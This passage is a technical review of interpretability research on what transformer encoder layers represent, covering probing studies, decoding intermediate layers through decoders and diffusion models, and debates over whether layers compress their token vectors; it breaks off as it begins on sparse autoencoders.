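Older language software first labelled each word's part of speech, then parsed the grammar, identified who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally matched expressions that referred to the same thing (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, tested whether BERT's layers follow a similar order. They froze the 24-layer version of BERT and trained probes for eight such tasks. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence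 had to come through the encoder.

They measured depth in two ways. In the first, a probe reads a weighted average of all the layers, with weights learned in training. The average layer number under these weights is the task's centre of gravity. In the second, they trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded how much each new layer raised the score. The expected layer is the average layer number weighted by these gains. Suppose the score is 80 with the starting word vectors alone, then 88, 92 and 93 as layers 1, 2 and 3 become available. The gains are 8, 4 and 1, so the expected layer is (1 × 8 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 1)/13, or about 1.5.

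By both measures, word class comes earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. People often summarise this as word class in the early layers, syntax in the middle layers and meaning in the late layers.

The results were less orderly than the summary suggests. For many tasks, most of the gains came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to easy cases that a probe can guess from simple statistics. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread across almost the whole network. The probe already identified 89% of word classes correctly at layer 0, before any attention, because most words nearly always belong to the same class.

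Some sentences departed from the average order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place. Deeper in the network, they identified it as the thing being "smoked", then relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team. Tenney and colleagues interpret this as a higher-level decision correcting a lower-level one. The probes show the order of the two changes, but don't show that the first caused the second.

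### What later probing kept and revised

The rough order has held up better than the idea that each kind of information has its own layers. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, but the information was spread across more layers than the peaks suggested. The multilingual model's most informative layers also came earlier. *A Primer in BERTology* (2020) describes a conflicting study by Liu and colleagues, in which probes identified word class best from BERT's middle layers. The studies used different sets of tasks.

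They may also have measured different things. A probe with access to a layer and all the layers before it shows when information first becomes available, while a probe on a single layer shows where it is easiest to read. Information can appear early and remain readable through the later layers.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, including two versions of BERT and the newer encoder DeBERTa. In English, linear probes identified a word's inflection, such as whether a verb is in the past tense, with an accuracy of about 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth. Their accuracy at identifying the dictionary word, such as "walk" for "walked", started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell with depth, most steeply in the encoders.

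Li and Subramani also ran a control task that assigned a random label to each word form. The probes did almost as well on the random labels as on the dictionary words, so Li and Subramani conclude that the high early accuracy mostly reflects surface correlations. But this control is hard to interpret for word identity, because a vector that identifies the word form is enough to solve both tasks. Li and Subramani also note that dictionary words far outnumber inflections, which may explain part of the decline.

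Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, tested a much wider range of properties. They fitted linear probes for 58 measures of words, such as frequency, concreteness and emotional tone, to every layer of five encoders and five decoder-only models. Most of the measures came from human ratings and behavioural experiments. In both kinds of model, frequency and other lexical properties peaked in earlier layers than sensory, emotional and social ones, which broadly supports the order found in older work.

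The exact location of a property in the network depended on the method used to obtain a word's vector. Some vectors came from the word alone, some from a fixed question about the word, and some from an average over 50 natural sentences. The choice of method mattered about as much as the choice of model. With context, the profiles across layers were flatter, and large parts of the network stayed at 80 to 90% of the peak.

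Tikhomirova and Wulff also report that the final layer was never the best. Their main measure, selectivity, is the probe's R² on the real ratings minus its R² on shuffled ratings. An R² of 1 is a perfect prediction, 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and a negative value is worse than that. R² on shuffled ratings ranged from −0.58 to −0.01, so a layer can have higher selectivity than another layer that predicts the real ratings better. For example, a layer with an R² of 0.50 on real ratings and −0.20 on shuffled ones would have a selectivity of 0.70, while a layer with 0.52 and −0.05 would have only 0.57.

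The last fifth of encoder layers contained 7% of the best layers by selectivity, but 30% by plain R². The late decline was small by either measure, averaging 0.054 in selectivity and 0.027 in R².

### Giving the decoder an unfinished code

Researchers can only use a probe to find properties they have thought to label. If the encoder is paired with a decoder, they can instead give the decoder the output of an intermediate encoder layer and look at what it produces. The idea comes from the logit lens, a 2020 method that applies a decoder-only model's output matrix to its middle-layer vectors. *DecoderLens* (Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2023) extended it to encoders.

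In an encoder–decoder transformer, the decoder reads the encoder's final vectors through cross-attention, where the queries come from the decoder and the keys and values from the encoder. DecoderLens changes only which vectors the decoder reads:

1. Run the encoder on the input and stop after layer i.
2. Apply the normalisation that normally follows the last layer.
3. Give the resulting vectors to the decoder in place of the final ones.
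4. Let the decoder generate its output as usual.

No extra training is involved. In symbols, the output for input w is Dec(f(Enc(w)ᵢ)), where f is the final normalisation.

The clearest results come from a small model that Langedijk and colleagues trained to find truth values that make a logical formula true. One formula was "exactly one of not-d and not-a". Given the output of layer 3 of the six-layer encoder, the decoder set both a and d to false, along with an irrelevant variable. These values satisfy each "not" separately but make the whole formula false. From layer 4 onwards, the decoder correctly set a to false and d to true.

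Other formulas followed the same pattern. Layer 3 was enough for simple lists of conditions joined by "and", but not for formulas that required comparing two variables. In 87% of those cases, its solution ignored the comparison for at least one part of the formula. Layers 5 and 6 often removed variables that a correct answer didn't need. These results suggest that each variable's vector first collects information from its immediate surroundings and only later from other variables.

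The translation model NLLB showed a similar progression. One English sentence said a man called Siminoff had appeared on the shopping television channel QVC in late 2017. From layer 1's output, the decoder wrote fluent French about television that had nothing to do with the sentence. From layer 4's, it wrote that the television channel had been put up for sale. The translation described the correct event at layer 5, included "shopping" at layer 7, and changed "in 2017" to "late 2017" at layer 11. Quality rose sharply about halfway through the encoder for translation into French, Italian and Dutch, but not into Xhosa and Zulu.

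*Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers* (2021) also found signs that encoders already translate words, and used this to redesign the model. An English–German system with 18 encoder layers and 4 decoder layers ran 1.4 times as fast and scored 1.42 points higher on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The higher score is consistent with encoders translating words, though a deeper encoder might help for other reasons.

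In question answering, intermediate layers sometimes did better than the last. Langedijk and colleagues asked three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 for the capitals of 193 countries. In every model, an intermediate layer gave more correct answers than the final layer when the questions were capitalised normally, but the final layer did best when they were in lower case. For Colombia, one model gave Bogotá at layer 12, Buenos Aires at layer 19 and "bogota" at layer 24.

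They conclude that Flan-T5 encodes geographical information better in its middle layers, but the decoder may have supplied the capital itself. If layer 12 passes on only the question and the name Colombia, a decoder that has learned the fact can still answer Bogotá. A correct output therefore shows only that the layer contains enough information for this decoder to produce the answer.

### Pictures from unfinished prompts

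Image generators produce a more detailed output. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors, and a diffusion model uses these to turn random noise into a picture. In *Diffusion Lens*, Toker, Orgad and colleagues (2024) stopped the text encoder at an intermediate layer, applied its final normalisation and used the diffusion model to generate a picture from the resulting vectors. They studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, which uses a CLIP text encoder, and Deep Floyd, which uses T5, a text encoder trained only on language. Human annotators and GPT-4V answered about 66,560 questions about the pictures, such as whether a given object was present.

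The main results cover prompts for which the complete encoder's output led to a correct image. In Deep Floyd, whose encoder has about 24 layers, single objects appeared in the images between layers 4 and 16, objects in the right colour between layers 16 and 20, and two objects that each had the right colour between layers 20 and 24.

Relations between objects appeared in later layers than the objects themselves. For "A cake on a cloud", the image from layer 8 showed a cake decorated with a cloud, the image from layer 20 showed clouds as frosting, and only the image from the final layer showed the cake on a cloud. Toker and colleagues describe the early layers as a "bag of concepts", containing the objects but not the connections between them.

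Rare concepts also took more layers to appear. Common animals such as kangaroos appeared as early as layer 8, while rare ones such as the dik-dik, a small antelope, were mostly accurate only near the top. With T5, the pictures of rare animals first showed some animal, then the right kind, such as a mammal, and then the species. With CLIP, the first meaningful picture already looked much like the final one. Celebrities' faces became recognisable only in the last layers, after the figure, hair and clothing had appeared.

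The two encoders also differed in which of two objects appeared first. Toker and colleagues used prompts in which one noun depends grammatically on the other, as "flowers" depends on "vase" in "a vase of flowers". With T5, the main noun's object appeared earlier in about 51% of cases and the dependent noun's in about 35%, regardless of word order. With CLIP, the object mentioned first in the prompt appeared earlier in 55 to 58% of cases, regardless of grammatical role. Each comparison used only 40 prompts, and the encoders differ in so many ways that the cause is unclear.

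When the last layer's picture was wrong for a prompt about relations or a single coloured object, an earlier layer had produced a correct one about 80% of the time. This suggests that later layers can damage information that was already usable. But each prompt had five or six earlier pictures, and only one had to be correct to count as a success, so some of these successes may be luck.

### Isolating one block of an image encoder

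In *Decoding Vision Transformers*, Takatsuki, Joseph and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to the 48-layer CLIP image encoder of Kandinsky 2.2, whose diffusion model can turn image codes back into pictures. When they decoded the residual stream, the pictures began to resemble the input at around layer 30. When they decoded the output of a single attention head, many heads gave similar pictures that had little to do with the input.

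This is probably because one head's output is only a small part of a complete code. Normalisation scales it up to full size, and the diffusion model then generates from a vector unlike any it received in training.

Takatsuki and colleagues therefore developed the Diffusion Steering Lens, which places the head's contribution inside a complete code. They run the encoder once on the real picture and once on random noise, and record the chosen head's output in each run, x and x*. In the noise run, they replace x* with

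x* + α(x − x*), with α = 100

If one coordinate of the head's output is 0.3 for the picture and 0.1 for noise, the new value is 0.1 + 100 × 0.2 = 20.1, which makes the head's contribution large enough to dominate the final code. Every later head and feed-forward block is also held at its output from the noise run, so that the picture shows only this head's direct contribution.

To check the pictures, the researchers pasted objects such as a flower onto ImageNet photographs. They asked a vision-language model which heads' pictures clearly showed the flower, then removed those heads' outputs. This moved the encoder's code back towards that of the original photograph, and moved it further than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads whose pictures didn't show a flower. Choosing heads by their pictures worked nearly as well as choosing them by measuring the effect of removing each one.

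The link was weaker in another test. Removing heads whose pictures resembled the input tended to change the code more, but removing some of them had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network compensated. Takatsuki and colleagues warn that multiplying a vector by 100 may change what it represents and that the diffusion model can add details of its own.

### Inside a speech recogniser

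Speech encoders start from sound, so they need more layers before a decoder can produce a sentence from their vectors. Langedijk and colleagues applied DecoderLens to the 24-layer encoder of Whisper-medium, one of OpenAI's speech recognisers. In a typical example, the first seven layers gave empty transcripts, the next few gave unrelated words, and layer 15 gave most of the sentence. The phrase "not in use" came out as "not news" until layer 20, where it became "not used", and it was correct from layer 21. Translation into English needed later layers than transcription.

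Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, combined this method with probes and patching on the larger Whisper-large-v3, whose encoder has 32 layers. Linear probes on the encoder identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25, up from 55.5% at layer 0. The probes also distinguished clean recordings from noisy or difficult ones with 90.0% accuracy at layer 27, up from 58.4%. The accent result is uncertain because the main text gives 97.0% at layer 22 for four accents, but the appendix lists 79.0% at layer 20 and 82.5% at layer 25.

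Other probes classified spoken words into one of two categories, such as fruits or clothing. Their accuracy rose with depth and averaged 85.6% in the last layer. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder represents meaning as well as sound. However, words in some categories also share sounds. Countries were the easiest category to identify, and many of their names end in "-ia" or "-land".

The patching experiment used 700 synthetic sentences in which an unlikely word sounds like a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener would expect "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 cases. The researchers then replaced the activations of individual components with activations from white noise. This restored the spoken word in 130 of those cases when they patched the encoder, 126 when they patched the decoder, and 136 overall.

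Glazer and colleagues take this as direct evidence that the encoder contributes to the bias towards expected words. But at least 120 of the 153 errors could be corrected from either the encoder or the decoder, so the experiment doesn't locate the bias in the encoder. They also tried many components on each sentence. If Whisper gave "rice" and "lice" nearly equal probability, disturbing any one of many components might have changed its output.

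Their results on other errors concern the decoder. A probe on decoder layer 22 distinguished perfect transcripts from very bad ones with 93.4% accuracy on one collection of recordings and 88.1% on another. In 102 recordings that tended to make Whisper repeat itself endlessly, patching the cross-attention of decoder layer 23 with activations from a clean recording stopped the repetition in 76% of cases. Also patching layer 18, where a single head was responsible for most of the effect, raised this to 89%. Patching self-attention or the feed-forward blocks had no measurable effect.

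### When a blank output is misleading

The main objection to all these methods is that the decoder is trained only on final-layer vectors. Suppose the decoder reads only the second coordinate of a vector. If an encoder stores "the speaker said yes" in the first coordinate at layer 10 and moves it to the second at layer 11, the decoder would produce nothing from layer 10, even though the information is there. Langedijk and colleagues call this representational drift and suspect that it causes the empty and invented outputs decoded from early layers.

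Glazer and colleagues found that layers 0 to 22 of Whisper-large-v3's encoder mostly gave empty transcripts or stray punctuation. Yet their probes could already tell several categories of words apart at layers 18 to 21.

The outputs of later layers were also misleading. For a recording that began "Yes, I need repose", layer 26 gave "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom", apparently because the decoder completed the sentence from its first few words. Around layer 30, about 60% of the recordings produced endless repetition, and only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts. In Whisper-medium, most of the sentence was readable less than two thirds of the way through the encoder. This large difference between two versions of the same system suggests that the method partly measures how well the decoder handles unfamiliar vectors.

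A different decoder can help separate the two effects. According to Glazer and colleagues, the speech model Qwen2-Audio uses the same frozen encoder as Whisper-large-v3, but with a language model as its decoder. Qwen2-Audio gave accurate transcripts from the encoder's last five layers, so layers that made Whisper's decoder repeat itself did contain what was said. From earlier layers, it often produced "Kids are talking by the door", a phrase that probably comes from its training data. The phrase appeared at least once for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language.

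Researchers use several other controls. Applying the final normalisation corrects the scale of the vectors but not changes in their direction. Without it, Diffusion Lens produced meaningless pictures. To test the decoder alone, Langedijk and colleagues fed random noise to the decoder of their logic model. It still wrote variables and truth values in the right order, so researchers can't infer anything about the encoder from an answer being well formed. The team also calculated that 29% of well-formed answers would be correct by chance, and the first two layers scored below that.

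One can also train a small linear map that translates each layer's vectors into the form the decoder expects, as Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens does for decoder-only models. The Jacobian lens serves a similar purpose. Langedijk and colleagues mention training such a map as a remedy but didn't try it. Toker and colleagues avoided learned maps because these may add information that the layer doesn't contain.

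The most thorough control is to train a new network on each layer's vectors. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (Ciferri, Boccato and colleagues, 2026) did this for a small Whisper encoder, training each network to predict brain recordings from nine people who listened to a podcast. The middle layers gave the best predictions, so the last layer isn't the most informative for every purpose.

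### Which layer should a vision-language model use?

The same problem arises in vision-language models, which pass vectors from an image encoder to a language model through a small network called a projector. Many of these models use the encoder's second-to-last layer. *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this choice by training a separate vision-language model for each of the 24 layers of a CLIP encoder, so that each layer was tested with a model adapted to it.

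Reading text in pictures needed deep layers. On one test, the score was 24 with layer 1, 200 with layer 18 and 233 with layer 23, the usual choice. Layer 18 did better than layer 23 on a test of spatial relations and depth, with 47.3% against 44.3%. Layers 13 to 20 gave the best result on about a third of the benchmarks. Combining early, middle and late layers improved on the usual choice more consistently than any single layer did.

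Small differences between layers may not mean much, though. In Chen and colleagues' results, layers 18 to 22 scored 54.4, 48.3, 54.8, 49.5 and 54.5% on one general test. Neighbouring layers differ by only one block, so these scores probably include some variation between training runs.

In *Seeing Before Answering*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed which encoder layer two trained models use, without retraining them. LLaVA-Video has a 27-layer SigLIP encoder and normally uses layer 26. Video-LLaVA has a 24-layer CLIP encoder and normally uses layer 23.

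| Task | LLaVA-Video: best layer (gain over default, in points) | Video-LLaVA: best layer (gain over default, in points) |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 27 (1.3) | 23 (0) |
| Detecting absent objects | 27 (0.4) | 22 (0.7) |
| Counting and spatial relations | 27 (1.7) | 20 (3.3) |
| Depth and distance | 27 (1.2) | 21 (1.5) |
| General reasoning | 27 (0.9) | 21 (0.6) |
| Recognising actions in video | 25 (1.5) | 22 (1.0) |
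| Estimating gaze in video | 23 (1.7) | 21 (0.6) |

The usual layer was the best in only one of the 14 cases, but the gains from using a different layer were small, and the best layers were all late in the encoder. Picking the highest of many scores on the same questions would also produce some gain by chance. The action test had 500 examples, so a gain of 1.5 points is seven or eight more correct answers. Layer 27's advantage on all five image tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

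Liu and colleagues' method favours the usual layer because the projector was trained on it, so earlier layers might still do better with a projector of their own. Chen and colleagues' retrained models suggest this may be true for spatial tasks, where their best CLIP layers were 17 and 18, compared with 20 and 21 in Video-LLaVA.

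## Is each encoder layer a step of compression?

The layer-by-layer studies show what a decoder or a probe can find at each depth, but not why the layers transform the vectors as they do. One proposed explanation is that every layer compresses them. Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for this in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*. They derived a transformer-like network called CRATE from a formula for compression. Each block of CRATE approximates one step of optimising that formula. They argue that ordinary transformers do much the same thing.

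### The coding rate

Let Z be a matrix whose n columns are the token vectors of one picture or text, each with d numbers. If the vectors follow a bell curve centred on zero, storing one of them to a precision of ε takes roughly

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d/(nε²)) ZZᵀ)

bits. This is the coding rate. The determinant is a product of eigenvalues, so the formula adds up a cost for each perpendicular direction that the tokens occupy.

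With four tokens in a plane and ε² = 0.5, d/(nε²) equals 1. The tokens (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2) spread out in both directions. The diagonal entries of ZZᵀ are 8 and 8, so the rate is ½ log₂(9 × 9), or 3.17 bits. The tokens (2, 0), (2, 0), (−2, 0) and (−2, 0) have the same lengths but lie on a line. The diagonal entries are now 16 and 0, so the rate drops to ½ log₂ 17, or 2.04 bits. Doubling every vector in the spread-out set raises its rate to 5.04 bits, so the rate depends on length as well as direction.

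A low rate is a poor goal on its own, because setting every token to zero achieves it. CRATE's objective is therefore to maximise

R(Z) − Rᶜ(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀

Rᶜ is the sum of the tokens' coding rates when projected onto each of several low-dimensional subspaces. The model learns these subspaces during training, one for each attention head. ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The best tokens together fill the whole space, but are compact within each subspace and have few nonzero entries. The penalty favors tokens that line up with the coordinate axes. Rotating the spread-out set by 45 degrees leaves R at 3.17 bits but raises the number of nonzero entries from four to eight.

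### From the objective to a layer

A CRATE layer first tries to lower Rᶜ. Let the columns of Uₖ be a basis for subspace k, which has p dimensions, and let Aₖ = UₖᵀZ be the projected tokens. With natural logarithms, the gradient of Rᶜ is

γ Σₖ UₖAₖ(I + γAₖᵀAₖ)⁻¹, where γ = p/(nε²)

AₖᵀAₖ is the table of dot products between the projected tokens. For a small matrix M, (I + M)⁻¹ is close to I − M. A step against the gradient therefore shrinks each token's projections, then adds back a mixture of all the tokens, weighted by their dot products. Yu and colleagues pass the dot products through a softmax, and the mixture becomes

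Σₖ UₖAₖ softmax(AₖᵀAₖ)

This is multi-head attention, except that the single matrix Uₖᵀ produces the queries, the keys and the values.

The second step makes the tokens sparse, using sparse coding with a learned dictionary D and no negative entries. One step of a standard algorithm gives

ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where η is the step size. Like a feed-forward block, this step multiplies by learned weights and applies a ReLU. Subtracting ηλ before the ReLU creates the zeros. Suppose that ηλ is 0.1 and that D happens to leave a token unchanged, so the middle term vanishes. The token (0.9, 0.05, −0.4) then becomes (0.8, 0, 0).

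### An attention step that expands

The derivation calls for shrinking the old projections before adding the attention result, but the layer Yu and colleagues built adds the result to the old vectors at full size. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) showed that this reverses the intended effect.

An example with a single token, represented by one number z, shows why. If z = 0.5 and γ = 1, the rate is ½ log₂(1 + z²), or 0.16 bits. The exact gradient is z/(1 + z²) = 0.4, so a step of size 1 moves z to 0.1 and the rate falls to 0.007 bits. The approximate gradient is z − z³. If the layer keeps only the −z³ term, the same step moves z up to 0.625 and the rate rises to 0.24 bits.

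Hu and colleagues ran 12 such attention steps on 196 random tokens, and Rᶜ rose at every step. But in complete CRATE networks with random starting weights, the whole objective improved through about the first nine of 12 layers before getting worse. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the second step also compresses, which would make up for the rise in Rᶜ from the attention step. As they trained the networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs, however, the objective got worse at almost every layer.

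They also tried flipping the sign of the attention step so that it actually compresses. On CIFAR-10 this raised accuracy to 81.5%, from 76.9% for the version that follows the published derivation literally. The CRATE that Yu and colleagues use has a separately learned output matrix, which the derivation doesn't justify, and it reached 86.7%. So following the objective more faithfully doesn't explain the network's accuracy.

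The objective has some predictive value. Among CRATE variants of a single width, its rank correlation with the gap between training and validation loss was 0.445, the highest of 23 measures, though the next highest was 0.415. Adding the objective to the training loss raised CRATE's accuracy by only 0.12 points.

### Running the layers backwards

An autoencoder also needs a decoder. In *Masked Completion via Structured Diffusion with White-Box Transformers*, Pai, Wu and colleagues (2024) built one by reversing CRATE's layers. They trained the encoder and decoder to fill in the hidden parts of ImageNet pictures, as ViT-MAE does.

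Their argument starts from denoising. If tokens lie close to a set of subspaces with a little noise added, then under certain conditions a step that lowers Rᶜ moves each token towards the nearest subspace, as a denoiser would. The equation that describes this movement can be run in reverse, which gives the decoder layer. It first multiplies the tokens by a learned matrix E to undo the sparse coding, then subtracts an attention result where the encoder added one:

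Y′ = EY

Y″ = Y′ − attention(Y′)

Small steps can be nearly reversed this way. With the exact gradient and a step size of 0.2, a one-number token moves from 1 to 0.9. Adding 0.2 times the gradient at 0.9 brings it back to 0.9994. The sparse-coding step is harder to undo. In the earlier example, the token (0.9, −0.3, −0.1) would also have become (0.8, 0, 0), so no matrix can recover the original token from that output. Pai and colleagues therefore describe the inversion as partial, and they let the decoder learn its own subspaces.

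The larger model has 44.6 million parameters, compared with 143.8 million for the matching ViT-MAE, and its reconstructions looked about as good when 75% of the patches were hidden. This shows that the decoder as a whole can recover a picture, but not that each decoder layer reverses the corresponding encoder layer. The code was also less useful for other tasks. After further training on CIFAR-100, the model reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 87.0% for the large ViT-MAE and 83.0% for a ViT-MAE of about its own size.

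### What the layers do after training

Yu and colleagues tested whether CRATE's layers work as intended by measuring Rᶜ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each sparse-coding step, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images. Both measures fell through most of the trained network's layers, but much less consistently in an untrained network. Pai and colleagues found the same decline in their encoder using 10,000 images.

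This seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that training makes the objective worse. The two groups used different pictures and measured different things. Hu and colleagues' measure includes R, the rate of the whole set of tokens, which is supposed to stay high. If the tokens only become shorter, Rᶜ and R fall together, and the objective may not improve. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the values of Rᶜ at two layers aren't directly comparable.

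The more important test is on networks not designed to compress. In a longer version of the paper, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) made the same measurements on two ordinary vision transformers (ViTs) and found that neither optimised the objective. This is direct evidence against extending the account from CRATE to transformers in general.

The comparison between CRATE and ViT isn't conclusive, because the measures suit CRATE better. A CRATE layer ends in a ReLU, which produces exact zeros, while a ViT layer ends in a residual addition, which almost never does. Yu and colleagues also counted entries that were merely close to zero, which partly corrects for this difference. Rᶜ has a more serious problem, because an ordinary attention head has different matrices for queries, keys and values and so doesn't define a single subspace to measure in. Hu and colleagues give this as their reason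 for limiting their conclusions to the CRATE family. An ordinary ViT might still compress in some other sense, but the CRATE measurements aren't evidence that it does.

Zhou and Yang (2026) make a narrower claim than earlier work in this tradition. In *Structured Token Statistics Transformer*, they derive an attention-like step from an upper bound on the coding rate. They interpret only that step as gradient descent, and do not claim that normalisation, feed-forward blocks and separately learned layers all descend one shared objective. Their bound is tighter than an earlier one because it accounts for how pairs of features vary together. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 went from 86.42% to 86.81% in single runs. They note that a tighter bound does not guarantee better predictions.

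### The price of the design

CRATE is less accurate than ordinary transformers. When trained only on ImageNet, a CRATE with 22.8 million parameters classified 70.8% of pictures correctly, while a ViT of nearly the same size reached 72.4%. A CRATE with 77.6 million parameters reached only 71.3%, just below a ViT with 5.7 million. After pretraining on a larger collection of 14 million pictures, the best CRATE reached 79.5%, while a ViT with 2.6 times as many parameters reached 85.8%.

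Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling White-Box Transformers for Vision*, closed much of this gap with three changes to the sparse-coding block. Making the dictionary four times as wide added 5.3 points of accuracy, using a separate matrix to turn the sparse code back into tokens added 2.0, and a residual connection around the block added 0.7. With smaller image patches, the resulting model reached 83.2%, and a larger version reached 85.1%. Accuracy was still rising with size in an even larger version trained on captioned pictures, though a standard ViT of that size did better. On text, their 120-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.14 when they stopped training it a little over halfway through, compared with 2.85 for a GPT-2 of similar size.

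All three changes give the block features of an ordinary feed-forward block. With the residual addition, the wide code inside the block is still sparse, but the tokens that leave the layer no longer are. The scaling results therefore support a looser design than the one originally derived.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They replaced CRATE's blocks with ordinary transformer blocks, keeping the depth and width fixed. Accuracy rose from 74.2% to 79.2% with ordinary feed-forward blocks, to 77.8% with ordinary attention, and to 80.9% with both, which makes the network a ViT. But CRATE's attention maps matched the outlines of objects much better, scoring 23.9 for overlap against the ViT's 14.1, although neither network was trained on outlines. CRATE's restricted design seems to make the network easier to interpret, whether or not its layers compress.

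### Counting the bits in ordinary layers

A more direct test of whether ordinary layers compress is to try to store their outputs. In *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference*, de Andrade, Harell and Bajić (2026) wanted to run the first part of a network on one device and the rest on another, sending the vectors between the devices in as few bits as possible. They cut the network after a chosen layer, rounded the vectors to whole numbers, and trained a smaller network to predict the rounded values, since more predictable values take fewer bits. Training penalised both the number of bits and the errors in the final output.

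GPT-2 Small, a decoder-only model, normally uses 12,288 bits for each token's vector. When the model was cut after layer 3, it needed only about 150 bits per token to predict text as well as before. But later cuts needed more bits for the same performance. The number of bits needed also rose with depth in Pythia, another decoder-only model, and in ViT-B/16, an image encoder, but it fell in a convolutional ResNet.

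A layer can take more bits to store than the layer before it, even though, by the data processing inequality, it can't contain more information about the input. The inequality applies to the best possible code, and a practical code can use many more bits. Suppose a layer outputs a whole number from 0 to 7, all equally likely, and the next layer multiplies it by 10. There are still eight possible values, so an ideal code takes 3 bits for either layer. A codec that fits a smooth curve to the values and rounds to whole numbers would use about 3.3 more bits for the second layer, because its values cover a range ten times as wide. De Andrade and colleagues found that transformers stretch their vectors in a similar way. The determinant of the covariance matrix, which sets an upper bound on the bits such a codec needs, grew with depth in the three transformers and shrank in the ResNet.

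The logarithm of that determinant behaves much like R when ε is small. A rising R is consistent with CRATE's objective, which rewards it as long as Rᶜ stays low, but it contradicts the simpler idea that each transformer layer reduces the number of bits needed to store its tokens.

### Entropy in the middle layers

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses matrix entropy, which ignores the overall size of the vectors, so doubling every vector doesn't change it. Matrix entropy divides each eigenvalue of ZZᵀ by the sum of all the eigenvalues to get shares pᵢ, then computes −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. The four spread-out tokens have shares of ½ and ½, so their entropy is 1 bit. The tokens on a line have an entropy of 0. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of directions, which is 2 for the spread-out tokens and 1 for the tokens on a line.

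Within a single text, the entropy of Pythia's token vectors dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered, while the entropy of BERT's stayed high throughout. Skean and colleagues suggest that a model that predicts the next token has to filter out detail in its middle layers, while an encoder processes the whole text at once and can keep more detail. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar drop and recovery in newer decoder-only models from the Qwen and Llama families.

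Image models showed the same split. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from the earlier ones, had a valley in its middle layers, and those layers also performed best on ImageNet. Four image encoders trained with other objectives, including DINOv2 and MAE, kept improving up to the last layer. Skean and colleagues conclude that next-token training causes the valley in both text and image models. The comparison supports this conclusion, but AIM is the only image model in it that was trained this way.

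These measures depend on different properties of the vectors. They all differ from the stable rank of Golden's equivalent linear maps, which describes the gains of a map rather than the spread of the tokens.

| Measure | What lowers it | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Rᶜ | Shorter tokens, or fewer directions within the learned subspaces | Falls through most of CRATE |
| Share of nonzero entries | More exact zeros | Falls through most of CRATE |
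| Bits used by a trained codec | Values that the codec can predict more easily | Rises in ViT-B/16, GPT-2 and Pythia, falls in a ResNet |
| Matrix entropy | Fewer directions, or one token much longer than the rest | Stays high in BERT, dips midway in Pythia, Llama and Qwen |

Pythia appears in two rows with opposite results because its middle layers have low entropy but take more bits than its early ones. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) traces the low entropy to a single token. In the middle layers of decoder-only models, the vector for the marker at the beginning of the text often grows to at least a thousand times its earlier length. For example, four perpendicular token vectors of length 1 have an entropy of 2 bits. If one grows to length 100, its share of the total squared length becomes 0.9997 and the entropy falls to about 0.004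 bits, even though the other three are unchanged.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a token vector this long must lower the entropy. They then tested the explanation in Llama 3 8B by removing what the first feed-forward block adds to the marker. The marker stayed about as long as the other tokens, and the entropy stayed near 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. Skean and colleagues had already found that the valley appears after the residual additions and is much weaker in the blocks' own outputs, which is consistent with a long vector in the residual stream.

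Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still regard the middle layers as a phase of compression because, they note, the attention heads there put most of their weight on the marker. Its value vector is close to zero, so the tokens exchange little information. This is good evidence that the tokens mix less, but not that the layers discard content. Llama's blocks also normalise each token separately before using it. In the four-token example, the normalised tokens would again have an entropy of 2 bits.

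The valley also doesn't explain which layers are most useful. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts. Some intermediate layer beat the last one in nearly every task, by 2 to 16 points on average. They report this for all the architectures they tried, including BERT, which has no deep valley. A simpler explanation, which they also mention, is that the last layers specialise in the training task, such as predicting a missing word. MAE's steady improvement could fit this too, because it leaves reconstruction to a separate decoder. BEiT is harder to explain, since its encoder directly predicts the content of hidden patches, yet its last layer still did best.

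## Can the features inside an encoder be traced to the computation that makes them?

Measures such as the coding rate describe a layer's vectors as a group, so researchers can't use them to work out what any one vector represents or which weights produced that content. That requires a list of features, and single neurons make a poor list because many respond to several unrelated things. Most researchers therefore train a second, much simpler network on the encoder's activations and work with the features it learns.

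### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation vector x from the network under study and rebuilds it from a wide code z in which most entries are zero. A common version computes

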